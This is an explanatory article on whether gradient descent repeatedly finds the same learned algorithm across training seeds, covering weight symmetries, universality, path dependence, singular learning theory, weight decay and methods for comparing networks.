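# Whether learned algorithms are attractors that gradient descent finds again in every training run

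## What does it mean to call a learned algorithm an attractor?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights step by step until the network performs some task well. The procedure the trained network uses to get from a question to its answer is its learned algorithm. This algorithm comes from training rather than from a programmer, so researchers have to take the network apart to recover it. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same task often end up giving the same answers, but it is much less certain that they use the same algorithm. One view is that they do, because the task has a favoured solution to which training keeps returning. On this view the learned algorithm is an attractor, a term from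 the mathematics of systems that change over time.

### Training, seeds and the loss landscape

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four components: an architecture (how the neurons connect), a dataset, an objective that measures performance on that dataset, and a learning rule. The objective is usually a loss, a single number that falls as the answers improve. The learning rule is some version of gradient descent:

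$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the full list of weights after $t$ steps and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the weights lowers the loss slightly. The multiple $\eta$ is the learning rate. Most training estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of the data, which makes the weights' path noisy.

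Gradient descent starts from random weights, each typically drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The seed is the number that initializes the random number generator, and it determines the starting weights and usually also the order of the training data. Training the network again with another seed redraws everything that was left to chance without changing the designer's choices.

If a network had only two weights, you could draw its loss as a map in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss at that setting. This is called the loss landscape, and the same idea applies to networks with billions of weights, though it is harder to picture. Simon and colleagues compare training to a physical system that settles into equilibrium at a low point of its potential energy. A basin is a region of the landscape from which training descends to the same set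 of solutions, much as all the rain that falls in one catchment drains to the same lake.

### Four levels at which two runs can agree

Two networks can agree at four levels. The shallowest is outputs, where both give the same answers to the same inputs. They may also share an algorithm, meaning the sequence of intermediate quantities that a network computes between input and output, described without reference to particular neurons. The third level is features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity, and a circuit is the particular set of neurons and connections that carries out an algorithm. The deepest level is the weights. Identical weights guarantee agreement at every other level, but two networks can give identical outputs and still differ in their algorithms, features, circuits and weights.

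*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) shows that models trained on the same task can reach similar accuracy with very different weights. Schiffman trained three small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) from different seeds to predict the next symbol in a four-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. All three came close to the best accuracy the task allows, but the cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was near zero.

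Schiffman then searched each network's 64-dimensional internal state for a small subspace on which the task depends, and found a three-dimensional one in each of the three networks. Deleting this subspace cut accuracy to chance, while deleting everything else left accuracy intact. The subspaces lay at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to one another, but after a linear change of coordinates the activity in one matched the activity in another, with correlations averaging about 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule for how the activity moves from one symbol to the next. The rule's eigenvalues (numbers that characterise it in any coordinates) nearly matched those of the chain that had generated the data. The networks therefore agreed in their outputs and algorithm despite having different weights and using different directions.

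This is an easy case, though. A linear fit returns those eigenvalues whenever the network represents the four symbols as points in three dimensions that don't all lie in one plane, so training runs have very little freedom to learn different algorithms. Harder tasks give them more freedom to differ.

### Why the attractor cannot be a single weight setting

Take a network with a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of $h$ neurons, and swap two of those neurons, each together with its incoming and outgoing connections. The next layer receives the same contributions in a different order, and their sum does not change. A change of the weights that leaves the outputs as they were is a symmetry. Since $h$ neurons can stand in

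$$h! = h \times (h-1) \times \dots \times 2 \times 1$$

different orders, every solution with $h$ distinct neurons has $h!$ copies scattered over the landscape, all with exactly the same loss. Three neurons give 6 copies. The image networks that Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared had 96 units in their first layer, which already gives about $10^{150}$. Two of their later layers had 4,096 units each, and 4,096! is a number of more than 13,000 digits.

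Random initialization draws the weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution, so a run is equally likely to end in any of the reordered copies of a solution. For a layer of $h$ neurons, the chance that two seeds produce the same ordering is one in $h!$, however strongly the task favours the solution. A candidate for the attractor therefore has to be a class of equivalent solutions.

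Reordering neurons is only the simplest symmetry. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that networks trained from two seeds learn the same features if some rotation maps the feature directions of one onto those of the other. If so, their activity should look the same once a researcher has found the rotation, but their raw weights should still look different. Schiffman draws the same lesson from physics, where several mathematical descriptions can represent one physical state, and recommends studying what stays constant across equivalent descriptions.

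The class can also be too broad. If it includes every network with the right outputs, then every successful run reaches it by definition and the claim is trivially true. For the claim to be interesting, the class must include networks that differ only in the order of their neurons or the choice of coordinates, but exclude a network that gets the same answers by other means.

### Convergent learning and universality

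Li and colleagues asked in 2015 whether networks with similar performance learn "radically different sets of features" or largely the same ones, and called the second possibility convergent learning. They trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from four random starts, and the networks reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated best with it across thousands of images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others had no counterpart. Groups of units often spanned the same subspace in both networks even when the individual units did not match. Li and colleagues suggested this could happen if, for example, one network covered the range of human faces with six units and another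 with five, leaving one unit without a partner.

Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the question part of a research programme in *Zoom In*, which set out three speculative claims about neural networks. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation in four image networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also did not think correlated activity was enough to show that two neurons detect the same feature, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would correlate strongly and still be different features.

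Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new network. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study those. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others do not.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) calls the in-between case weak universality, in which common principles underlie the models but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In terms of the four levels, strong universality requires agreement down to features and circuits, weak universality requires only the same kind of algorithm, and neither requires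 the same weights.

Chughtai and colleagues tested networks on a family of tasks from group theory, the simplest of which is addition on a clock face. The networks all used the same general method, which turns each input into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer off the product. Several sets of matrices can solve any given task, and the networks differed in which sets they used, how many they used and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues counted this as evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong one. Because the tasks have known mathematical solutions, they could identify exactly what the runs shared. For transformers in general, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) describes the choice between strong and weak universality as unresolved, because researchers had not yet systematically measured how similar the learned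 parts are.

### Being reached and being returned to

All of this work compares finished networks. Calling a learned algorithm an attractor is also a claim about how training behaves along the way, and mathematicians have used the word in more than one sense. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) reviews two decades of competing definitions, most of which required some form of stability. In the strict sense relevant here, a system that starts close enough to the attractor stays close to it and approaches it over time. Milnor thought such requirements were too restrictive because they left no convenient word for the place where most starting points go. He proposed calling a set an attractor if a randomly chosen starting point has a positive chance of ending up there and no part of the set is superfluous.

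One of his examples shows how far apart the two senses can be. Let a point move around a circle by the rule

$$\theta \mapsto \theta + \sin^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is its angle. The point only ever moves forward, and it can come to rest only at 0 or at $\pi$, directly opposite. Half of all starting points end at each. Now push a point that rests at 0 forward by any amount, however tiny. It does not come back; it travels on to $\pi$. Each resting place draws in half the circle and neither survives a nudge in the wrong direction.

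When people who train networks call an algorithm an attractor, they usually mean that most runs end up there, whatever the seed. This is close to Milnor's sense, though his definition requires only a positive share of starting points to lead to the attractor, not a large one. The strict sense also includes a claim about what happens after a disturbance, so evidence for it has to come from experiments that introduce one.

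Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, did this with the weights. They partly trained a network, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and then trained both on identical data in an identical order, so that any later difference had to come from the alteration. They compared the results using the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two final weight settings, measured above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. A barrier near zero means that both networks are in the same basin, which here has a narrower sense than above and means a region of low loss that a straight line can cross. Changing a single weight very early in training reliably sent the copy to a different basin. The same change made later did not, although larger changes still could.

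Early training therefore fails the strict test for basins in this narrow sense. It may still pass the test for algorithms, because two networks can run the same algorithm even when there is a high loss barrier between them. For example, a network and a copy with its neurons shuffled compute exactly the same thing, but the loss halfway between them is usually high because the weights there are averages of unrelated neurons. So Kwok and colleagues also measured barriers after realigning the neurons and compared the networks' internal activity.

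### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) brought the question of nudges into the discussion of AI safety with *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Path dependence is the degree to which the final network depends on accidents and choices made earlier in training. They contrast two extremes. When path dependence is high, the circuits that form early vary between runs, survive to the end and shape whatever forms after them. When it is low, better circuits displace the early, clumsy ones, so runs end up alike whatever order they learn things in. Hebbar and Hubinger cared about the difference because inspecting a network halfway through training reveals a good deal about the final network if path dependence is high, but rather little if it is low. They did not say which extreme they thought was true in practice.

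The post's list of things to measure includes the strict notion of an attractor almost word for word. Suppose that networks fall into two distinct clusters, each with its own way of storing some fact. If the clusters are stable, further training undoes a small push on the weights, but a strong enough push moves the network over a ridge into the other cluster, where it stays. The post also describes a complication that does not arise in Milnor's systems, which run forever. Training stops, and a network may still be moving slowly from one solution to a better one when it does, so its designers may mistake an intermediate state for the final one.

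A disagreement in the comments brought out the gap between frequency and stability. One reader was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, on the ground that training replicates so well. Another replied that replication does not settle it. Imagine a solution that all but one in $10^{15}$ random starts reach. Picking out one case in $10^{15}$ takes

$$\log_2 10^{15} \approx 50$$

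bits of information, about as much as seven characters of plain text contain. A designer who changes a line of the training script makes a choice at least that specific, and could in principle produce an outcome that no amount of rerunning with fresh seeds would ever turn up.

The commenter illustrated this with a small network trained on toy data. Applying a penalty on the size of the weights for roughly the first 100 steps, then removing it, led to a different final boundary between the classes than training without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The first reader accepted the point but said that "path dependence" seemed the wrong name for it if the path hardly matters in ordinary runs.

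The 50 bits measure how rare an outcome is under random starts, not how hard it is to bring about on purpose. The argument shows that even complete agreement between seeds cannot rule out an easy way to steer training elsewhere. It does not show that such a way exists for any particular task, and a toy example on one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. A hundred steps under a penalty is also a much bigger disturbance than the infinitesimal ones in Milnor's examples. Training could return to a solution after every small disturbance, making it an attractor in the strict sense, and still reach a different solution if the procedure were deliberately changed at the start.

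### Three claims that can be tested separately

To call a learned algorithm an attractor is to make three claims. First, among networks that fit the training data equally well, those that run this algorithm have some property that gradient descent tends towards, such as smaller weights. Second, training reaches the algorithm from a wide range of random seeds. Third, training returns to it after a small disturbance to the weights or the training procedure.

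Any of the three can fail while another holds. Training may never reach a favoured solution, because the run ends too soon or because an early circuit already performs well enough. It may reach one solution from almost every seed but settle on another after a well-chosen perturbation. It may also return reliably to whichever of two solutions it found first, in which case the task has two attractors and the seed determines which one training reaches.

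## Why would training favour one solution over others that fit equally well?

Gradient descent changes the weights only to lower the loss, so when two solutions have the same loss, something else has to explain why training would end at one rather than the other. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The task may be so demanding that few other solutions exist, or one solution may take up more of the space of possible weights. A third explanation uses free energy, a Bayesian quantity that combines a solution's loss with the amount of room around it in that space. The fourth is the penalty on large weights that many designers add, which favours solutions with smaller weights.

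### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Training may have few solutions to choose from. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more any two solutions have in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extends the principle to models that learn many tasks at once. A network that can do ten tasks can also do any five of them, so the solutions to all ten are a subset of the solutions to the five.

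*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a controlled test using the coordinates of 5,075 cities and seven geometric tasks. Networks that each learned a different task developed distinct internal layouts of the cities. Networks that each learned several tasks developed similar layouts, even when they had no task in common. These results support the principle, but they also suggest that it applies only weakly to a network that learns one simple task.

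Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the idea into theorems. One kind of network they consider is built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit puts a kink in the layer's output at the point where it switches on. Now suppose that a linear map turns the activity of one network into that of another, both just before such a layer and just after it. A linear map that loses no information cannot remove a kink, so the kinks of the two networks have to coincide, and each unit that affects the result in one network has a counterpart in the other. If no network can solve the task with fewer than $m$ such units in a layer of $d$, then

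$$\text{fraction of matching units} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

Another theorem shows that if two networks agree at the output and neither contains redundant units, their units also match in the earlier layers, except for a set of weight settings with zero volume.

The redundancy condition matters a great deal because practical networks often have many more units than they need. If a task needs 100 units, the formula guarantees a match for every unit in a layer of 100 but only a tenth of the units in a layer of 1,000. The proofs don't show that gradient descent removes the surplus. Yamins and Nayebi leave this for future work, together with the assumption that learning does not steer networks towards the exceptional weight settings. In transformers, the unit-by-unit match also fails for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

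The principle also has a more basic limit. A demanding task can shrink the set of solutions, but if two algorithms remain, the principle doesn't explain why training would reach one more often than the other.

### Simple functions take up more of weight space

If you chose weights at random until the network fit the training data, you would usually get the function computed by the largest share of the weight settings that fit. The volume hypothesis is that functions which also work on new data have by far the largest share, so almost any method of fitting the data would find them. Simple functions have an advantage because many weight settings compute them. If a function needs only three of a layer's ten neurons, for example, the weights of the other seven are largely free to vary, as long as they don't disturb the output.

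*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S)$ is the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends at $f$. $P_B(f|S)$ is the probability that random weights compute $f$, given that they fit $S$. The two correlated closely across several standard networks and datasets, and SGD mostly found the few functions with a high $P_B$. This suggests that the preference for some functions over others comes mainly from the architecture, and that SGD adds only small corrections.

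*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares networks trained by SGD with networks whose weights were guessed at random. Widening the networks improved the accuracy of SGD on new data but barely changed that of random guessing, so SGD must have contributed something. Deepening them hurt both similarly, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simple model in which a product of matrices has to reproduce a target matrix. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails in this model when the network is wide compared with its depth, and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

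The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Across the three architectures and two datasets in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) suggests a narrower form of the hypothesis. Within a single basin, popular optimisers do not land on weights in proportion to volume, but volume might still predict which basin they reach.

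Even if the volume hypothesis were fully confirmed, it would not settle which algorithms training favours. These experiments sort networks by their outputs, so two algorithms that give the same outputs count as one. Comparing algorithms requires measuring the volume of parameter space around each solution.

### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides such a measure. It belongs to Bayesian statistics, in which a learner spreads probability over all settings of the weights instead of picking one. The learner starts with a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$ and, after seeing $n$ examples, gives each setting $w$ a posterior probability proportional to $e^{-nL(w)}\varphi(w)$. The loss $L(w)$ is the average, over those examples, of the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer.

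To compare two solutions, add up the posterior weight in a region around each one:

$$Z = \int_{\text{region}} e^{-nL(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw, \qquad F = -\log Z$$

$F$ is the free energy, and the region with the lower $F$ holds more of the posterior. A setting whose loss is $1/n$ above the lowest in the region has $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the best setting's weight, and one whose loss is $5/n$ above it has less than 1%. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is now the lowest loss in the region, multiplied by the volume of the settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of $L$.

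How large that volume is depends on the shape of the landscape. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume falls roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Every time you halve the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the volume falls by a factor of $2^\lambda$, so a solution with a low $\lambda$ has more room around it. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ gives $Z \approx e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, apart from constants, and taking logarithms gives

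$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

For an ordinary bowl with $d$ weights, where the loss rises in every direction, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Neural networks are different because their weights can often change without affecting the outputs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses the example of the loss $a^2b^2$ for two weights between $-1$ and $1$. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross rather than a point. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the near-optimal settings fill about 5.6% of the square, some 700 times as much as for the bowl $a^2 + b^2$. The bowl has $\lambda = 1$ and the cross $\lambda = 1/2$. (The cross also has a logarithmic factor in its volume, which the formula above leaves out.)

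Free energy makes the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity explicit. Suppose that solution A has a loss lower than solution B's by 0.001 and a $\lambda$ higher by 10. The difference in free energy is

$$F_A - F_B = -0.001\,n + 10\log n$$

and B is favoured as long as this is positive.

| Samples $n$ | Benefit of A's lower loss, $0.001\,n$ | Cost of A's higher $\lambda$, $10\log n$ | Favoured solution |
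|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69.1 | B |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | B |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115.1 | B |
| about 117,000 | 117 | 117 | neither |
| 130,000 | 130 | 117.8 | A |

The switch from B to A is abrupt. At 100,000 samples the posterior odds are more than three million to one for B, and at 130,000 they are about 200,000 to one for A. The crossing point depends on constants that the formula omits. A constant of 10 would move it by about 11,000 samples.

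If A and B had exactly the same loss, the first term would cancel and the posterior would favour the simpler solution at every $n$. With 10,000 samples and a difference in $\lambda$ of 1, the odds in its favour would be 10,000 to one. *Patterning* (2026) concludes that among algorithms with equal loss, $\lambda$ determines which one the posterior favours.

Some evidence suggests that $\lambda$ is lower for algorithms people would call simple. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated $\lambda$ separately for each attention head in a small language model. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. Heads that matched brackets, or that copied what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, had lower values than heads that memorised common word sequences.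 The researchers made each estimate by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average. This method assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is often untrue, and nobody knows the correct values for transformers. Wang and colleagues trust the ordering of their estimates more than the exact values.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, mentions a contrary result from a regression problem with sine waves. A wide network that memorised had a lower learning coefficient $\lambda$ than a compact model that generalised, because the wide network had so many redundant weights. A low $\lambda$ means that many weight settings near a solution in a given architecture fit about equally well, but it does not by itself identify the algorithm that a person would call simplest.

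### Does the Bayesian result hold for gradient descent?

SGD follows one path through the weights rather than spreading probability over all of them, so the theorem about free energy does not cover it. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

SGD would sample from the Bayesian posterior under special conditions, the main one being that the noise from random batches is equally strong in all directions and the same everywhere in the landscape (*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2017). *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) showed that the noise is in fact strongest in the directions in which the loss rises most steeply, which helps SGD escape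 from narrow minima. In 50 runs on small pictures of aeroplanes and cars, SGD ended on average in wider minima than a process whose noise was equally strong overall but did not depend on direction. So real noise may favour roomy solutions more than idealised noise does. However, the paper's measure of width ignored the nearly flat directions, which are the ones that most distinguish $\lambda$ from older measures.

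Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied what noise does to a network that has already reached zero loss. One of his examples, with particular numbers filled in, is the loss

$$V = x^4y^2$$

which is zero on both axes. Along the $x$-axis $\lambda$ is 1/2, and along the $y$-axis it is 1/4. Start on the $x$-axis and add small random kicks. The valley around the axis grows wider towards the crossing, because $x^4$ multiplies the penalty on $y$, and on average the kicks drive the point towards the wider part. The resulting drift is about $-2/x$, so it is ten times stronger at a distance of 0.01 from the crossing than at 0.1. The point eventually reaches the $y$-axis and stays on it.

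Larsson's theorem suggests that the same thing happens in general, with noise moving the weights along the zero-loss set towards ever lower $\lambda$. The theorem assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that the loss is a kind of smooth function that excludes networks with ReLU units. Larsson also describes a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the process converges to it. His argument concerns small learning rates on a fixed dataset, while Watanabe's formula concerns a growing number of samples, and connecting the two remains an open problem.

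The noise may also disappear before it has much effect. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, tested a free energy borrowed from thermodynamics, $F = U - TS$, where $U$ is the average training loss, $S$ measures how widely the weights spread, and the temperature $T$ sets how much that spread counts. In an image network too small to fit all its training data, SGD behaved as though it minimised this quantity, with a temperature that rose with the learning rate. A larger network that could fit all the data behaved the same way at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its temperature fell towards zero, and only the loss mattered. This happens because a perfect fit makes the gradient for every example vanish, so the random batches no longer produce any noise and the network stops drifting, whatever the value of $\lambda$ at that point.

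Some recent work tries to apply a local form of the theory to training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows a proposal to treat the neighbourhood of the weights at each point of training as a small Bayesian model. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a free energy from the dynamics of SGD. This free energy includes a term for the number of weight settings that share the same overall state, but the derivation covers only small fluctuations.

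The experimental evidence is mixed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracks an agent that learned to find cheese. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, fell in steps while its estimated $\lambda$ rose in steps. A Bayesian learner would also move from simple solutions to more accurate, complicated ones as it saw more data. The resemblance is suggestive, but the agent's steps occurred over training time, whereas the formula uses the number of samples.

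Lakkapragada tried to predict how long a network takes to grok, or jump to high test accuracy long after fitting the training data. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The change in free energy was related to the time to grok in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. In a second test on another toy model, even the direction of the relation depended on the method used to detect the jumps.

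A deeper objection is that the size of the region around a solution may matter less than how easily training can reach it. The informal post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* illustrates this with two craters whose floors look identical. One has steep sides all round, while the other has a long valley leading down into it and so collects starting points from a far larger area. As an invented example, suppose that ten weights each have an independent one-in-ten chance of starting close enough to their correct values. If the loss starts to fall only when all ten are close, one start in ten billion succeeds. If getting a particular five right already lowers the loss and leads on to the rest, one start in 100,000 succeeds.

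The post also claims that nothing interesting happens during a random walk among solutions of minimal loss. Larsson's later result casts doubt on that, at least for idealised noise. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who works on singular learning theory, replied to the post that he knew of nobody who equated SGD with Bayesian learning outside toy models. He expects the geometry of the landscape to control the path training takes as well as where it ends, with $\lambda$ as the most important measure but not the only one. Nobody has yet shown this for a realistic network, so a low $\lambda$ is only evidence that training will favour a solution if training can also reach it.

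### Weight decay and efficient circuits

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, called the squared norm. If two solutions have the same training error, the one with the smaller norm therefore has the lower total loss. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) applies this to circuits. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores for the right answers with a small norm.

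In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies both the scores and the squared norm by four, so scaling a circuit doesn't change the ratio between them. If one circuit needs a squared norm of 20 to produce a score of 10 and another needs 40, shifting norm from the second to the first raises the score without increasing the weight decay penalty. If both exist in the same network, loss and weight decay together strengthen the more efficient circuit until it produces the entire score.

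The theory explains grokking as a competition of this kind between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising circuit forms quickly, but it needs a larger norm as the dataset grows because it has more examples to store. The generalising circuit needs the same norm however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the generalising circuit above some critical dataset size and the memorising circuit below it. If so, a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalise when it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. Experiments confirmed this surprising prediction. Because they reversed the outcome by changing only the data, they are good evidence that efficiency partly determines which solution training favours.

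*When Data Falls Short* (2025) disputes that generalisation requires a shrinking norm. Its networks learned modular arithmetic and generalised without weight decay, while their norm rose throughout training. Weight decay is therefore not necessary for generalisation, though it may still have an effect when it is used. A rising norm is also compatible with a preference for efficient circuits. A larger score for the correct answer always lowers the usual classification loss, so the weights can keep growing whichever circuit produces the scores. To tell which of two circuits is more efficient, we have to compare their norms at equal scores. For modular addition, theorists have derived a related preference by assuming that training maximises the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one.

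Most of this evidence compares a general rule with memorised examples, which can differ greatly in efficiency. Two algorithms that both generalise might need nearly the same weight norm, in which case weight decay would only weakly favour one over the other. Weight decay also acts only on circuits that have begun to form, so the outcome can depend on how circuits compete during training.

### Solutions that tie on every count

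None of the four arguments gives a reason for training to favour one of two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, but this doesn't matter because both networks compute the same thing in the same way. Some tasks have symmetries of their own, and because of these the arguments also give no reason to favour one circuit over another that really is different.

Addition modulo a prime number $p$ is like adding hours on a clock face with $p$ hours. A network can solve it by placing the numbers around a circle, and its frequency $k$ is the whole number of times they wrap around. Suppose we rearrange the network's input and output weights so that it handles each number $a$ as it used to handle $2a$. It still adds correctly, because $2a + 2b = 2(a + b)$, but its frequency is now $2k$. The weights are the same but in different places, so the norm, $\lambda$ and the loss over the whole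 addition table are unchanged. Since $p$ is prime, multiplying by other numbers turns any frequency from 1 to $p-1$ into any other. So when training covers the full table, none of the four arguments can explain why a network learns one frequency rather than another. The choice has to come from the random start, or from the particular examples if the network sees only part of the table.

Other ties involve continuous changes, and here the noise of SGD can make a choice that the loss does not. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied this in deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Their starting point is an approximation from earlier work. To first order, SGD with learning rate $\eta$ behaves as if it minimised

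$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\right] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla\ell\|^2\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. The second term penalises solutions at which individual examples still pull hard on the weights, even if the pulls cancel on average.

A network with two weights shows how label noise breaks a tie between solutions. Suppose the network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and the correct product is 4. The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 2) then have the same loss. If the labels contain random noise, each example shifts $a$ by an amount proportional to $b$, and $b$ by an amount proportional to $a$. The resulting penalty is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 17 for the first pair and 8 for the second, so SGD drifts towards (2, 2). Training with infinitely small steps on the whole dataset would keep $b^2 - a^2$ at its initial value, so there would be no drift and the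 seed would determine the solution. For example, a run that started with a difference of 15 would end at (1, 4).

Ziyin and Chuang proved that in larger linear networks this penalty selects one internal representation, up to rotation and scaling. Two networks end up with matching activity in every pair of layers, even if they differ in depth and width and receive different linear encodings of their inputs. Almost all the other solutions with the same loss lack this property. The theorem first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which also reports the predicted match between two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits.

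The proof assumes that the layers are linear and wide enough to represent the target, and that the labels contain noise which affects every output direction and does not depend on the input. It also assumes that both networks have reached the global minimum of the modified loss in the limit of a tiny learning rate, but it does not show that SGD reaches this minimum. The assumption about label noise is particularly restrictive. Without noise, when a network fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero at every such solution and does not favour any of them.

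Even within linear networks, Ziyin and Chuang found several ways to break the agreement. One is weight decay, which would also favour (2, 2) in the example above, but in a network with many inputs it balances the sizes of the layers in a way that leaves the hidden activity dependent on how the inputs were encoded. Transforming the labels also breaks the agreement, as does a solution so sharp that SGD becomes unstable before reaching it. For real models, they cite alignment scores of around 0.2, compared with their theorem's prediction of 1.

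The theorem also leaves some solutions tied, because the penalty is the same for every rotation of the hidden activity, including any reordering of the neurons. Noise can therefore settle how two layers share the work, but the random initial weights still determine which neurons do it.

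## How can one tell whether two networks run the same algorithm?

To test whether training keeps returning to one algorithm, researchers must recognise that algorithm in networks with different weights. They can compare the weights, compare the activity, remove or swap parts, or fit a rule to how the activity changes over time. Schiffman's three Markov-chain transformers, introduced earlier, show what each method can establish.

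The four symbols of that chain form a ring. At each step the chain repeats the current symbol with probability 0.75 and moves to the next one with probability 0.25. The best strategy is therefore to always guess the current symbol, which is right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. All three networks reached 74.8% accuracy.

### Comparing the weights

The cosine similarity between these networks' weights was near zero, but this is weak evidence that they work differently. For example, suppose a layer has three neurons whose incoming weights are 3, −1 and −2. Moving each neuron one place along, with its connections, changes the list to −2, 3, −1. The cosine similarity between the two lists is −0.5, although the network computes exactly what it did before.

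A fair comparison has to undo such symmetries first. One way is to match each neuron with the neuron in the other network whose weights are most similar, then put the matched neurons in the same order. Matching neurons is not enough for transformers. For example, an attention head depends on the product of two weight matrices, so doubling one and halving the other has no effect on its output.

If the weights match after this alignment, the two networks compute the same thing in the same way, and no other method gives stronger evidence. A mismatch is much harder to interpret, because the researcher may have missed the best ordering or overlooked a symmetry, or the networks may implement the same algorithm with different circuits.

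The angles of 75 to 90 degrees between the networks' three-dimensional cores are equally weak evidence, because two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. On a scale from 0 to 1, such random subspaces have an average overlap of 3/64, or about 0.05, and Schiffman measured about 0.03 for the cores. The directions each network uses are arbitrary, so one can learn very little about the algorithm from the angles.

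### Comparing the activity

A second approach is to give both networks the same inputs and compare their responses. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the two networks' activity, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums rise and fall together as closely as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}(Xa,\ Yb)$$

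It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Rotating, reordering or stretching either network's activity does not change these correlations.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead asks whether two inputs that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. In its simplest form, with the average subtracted from each column,

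$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

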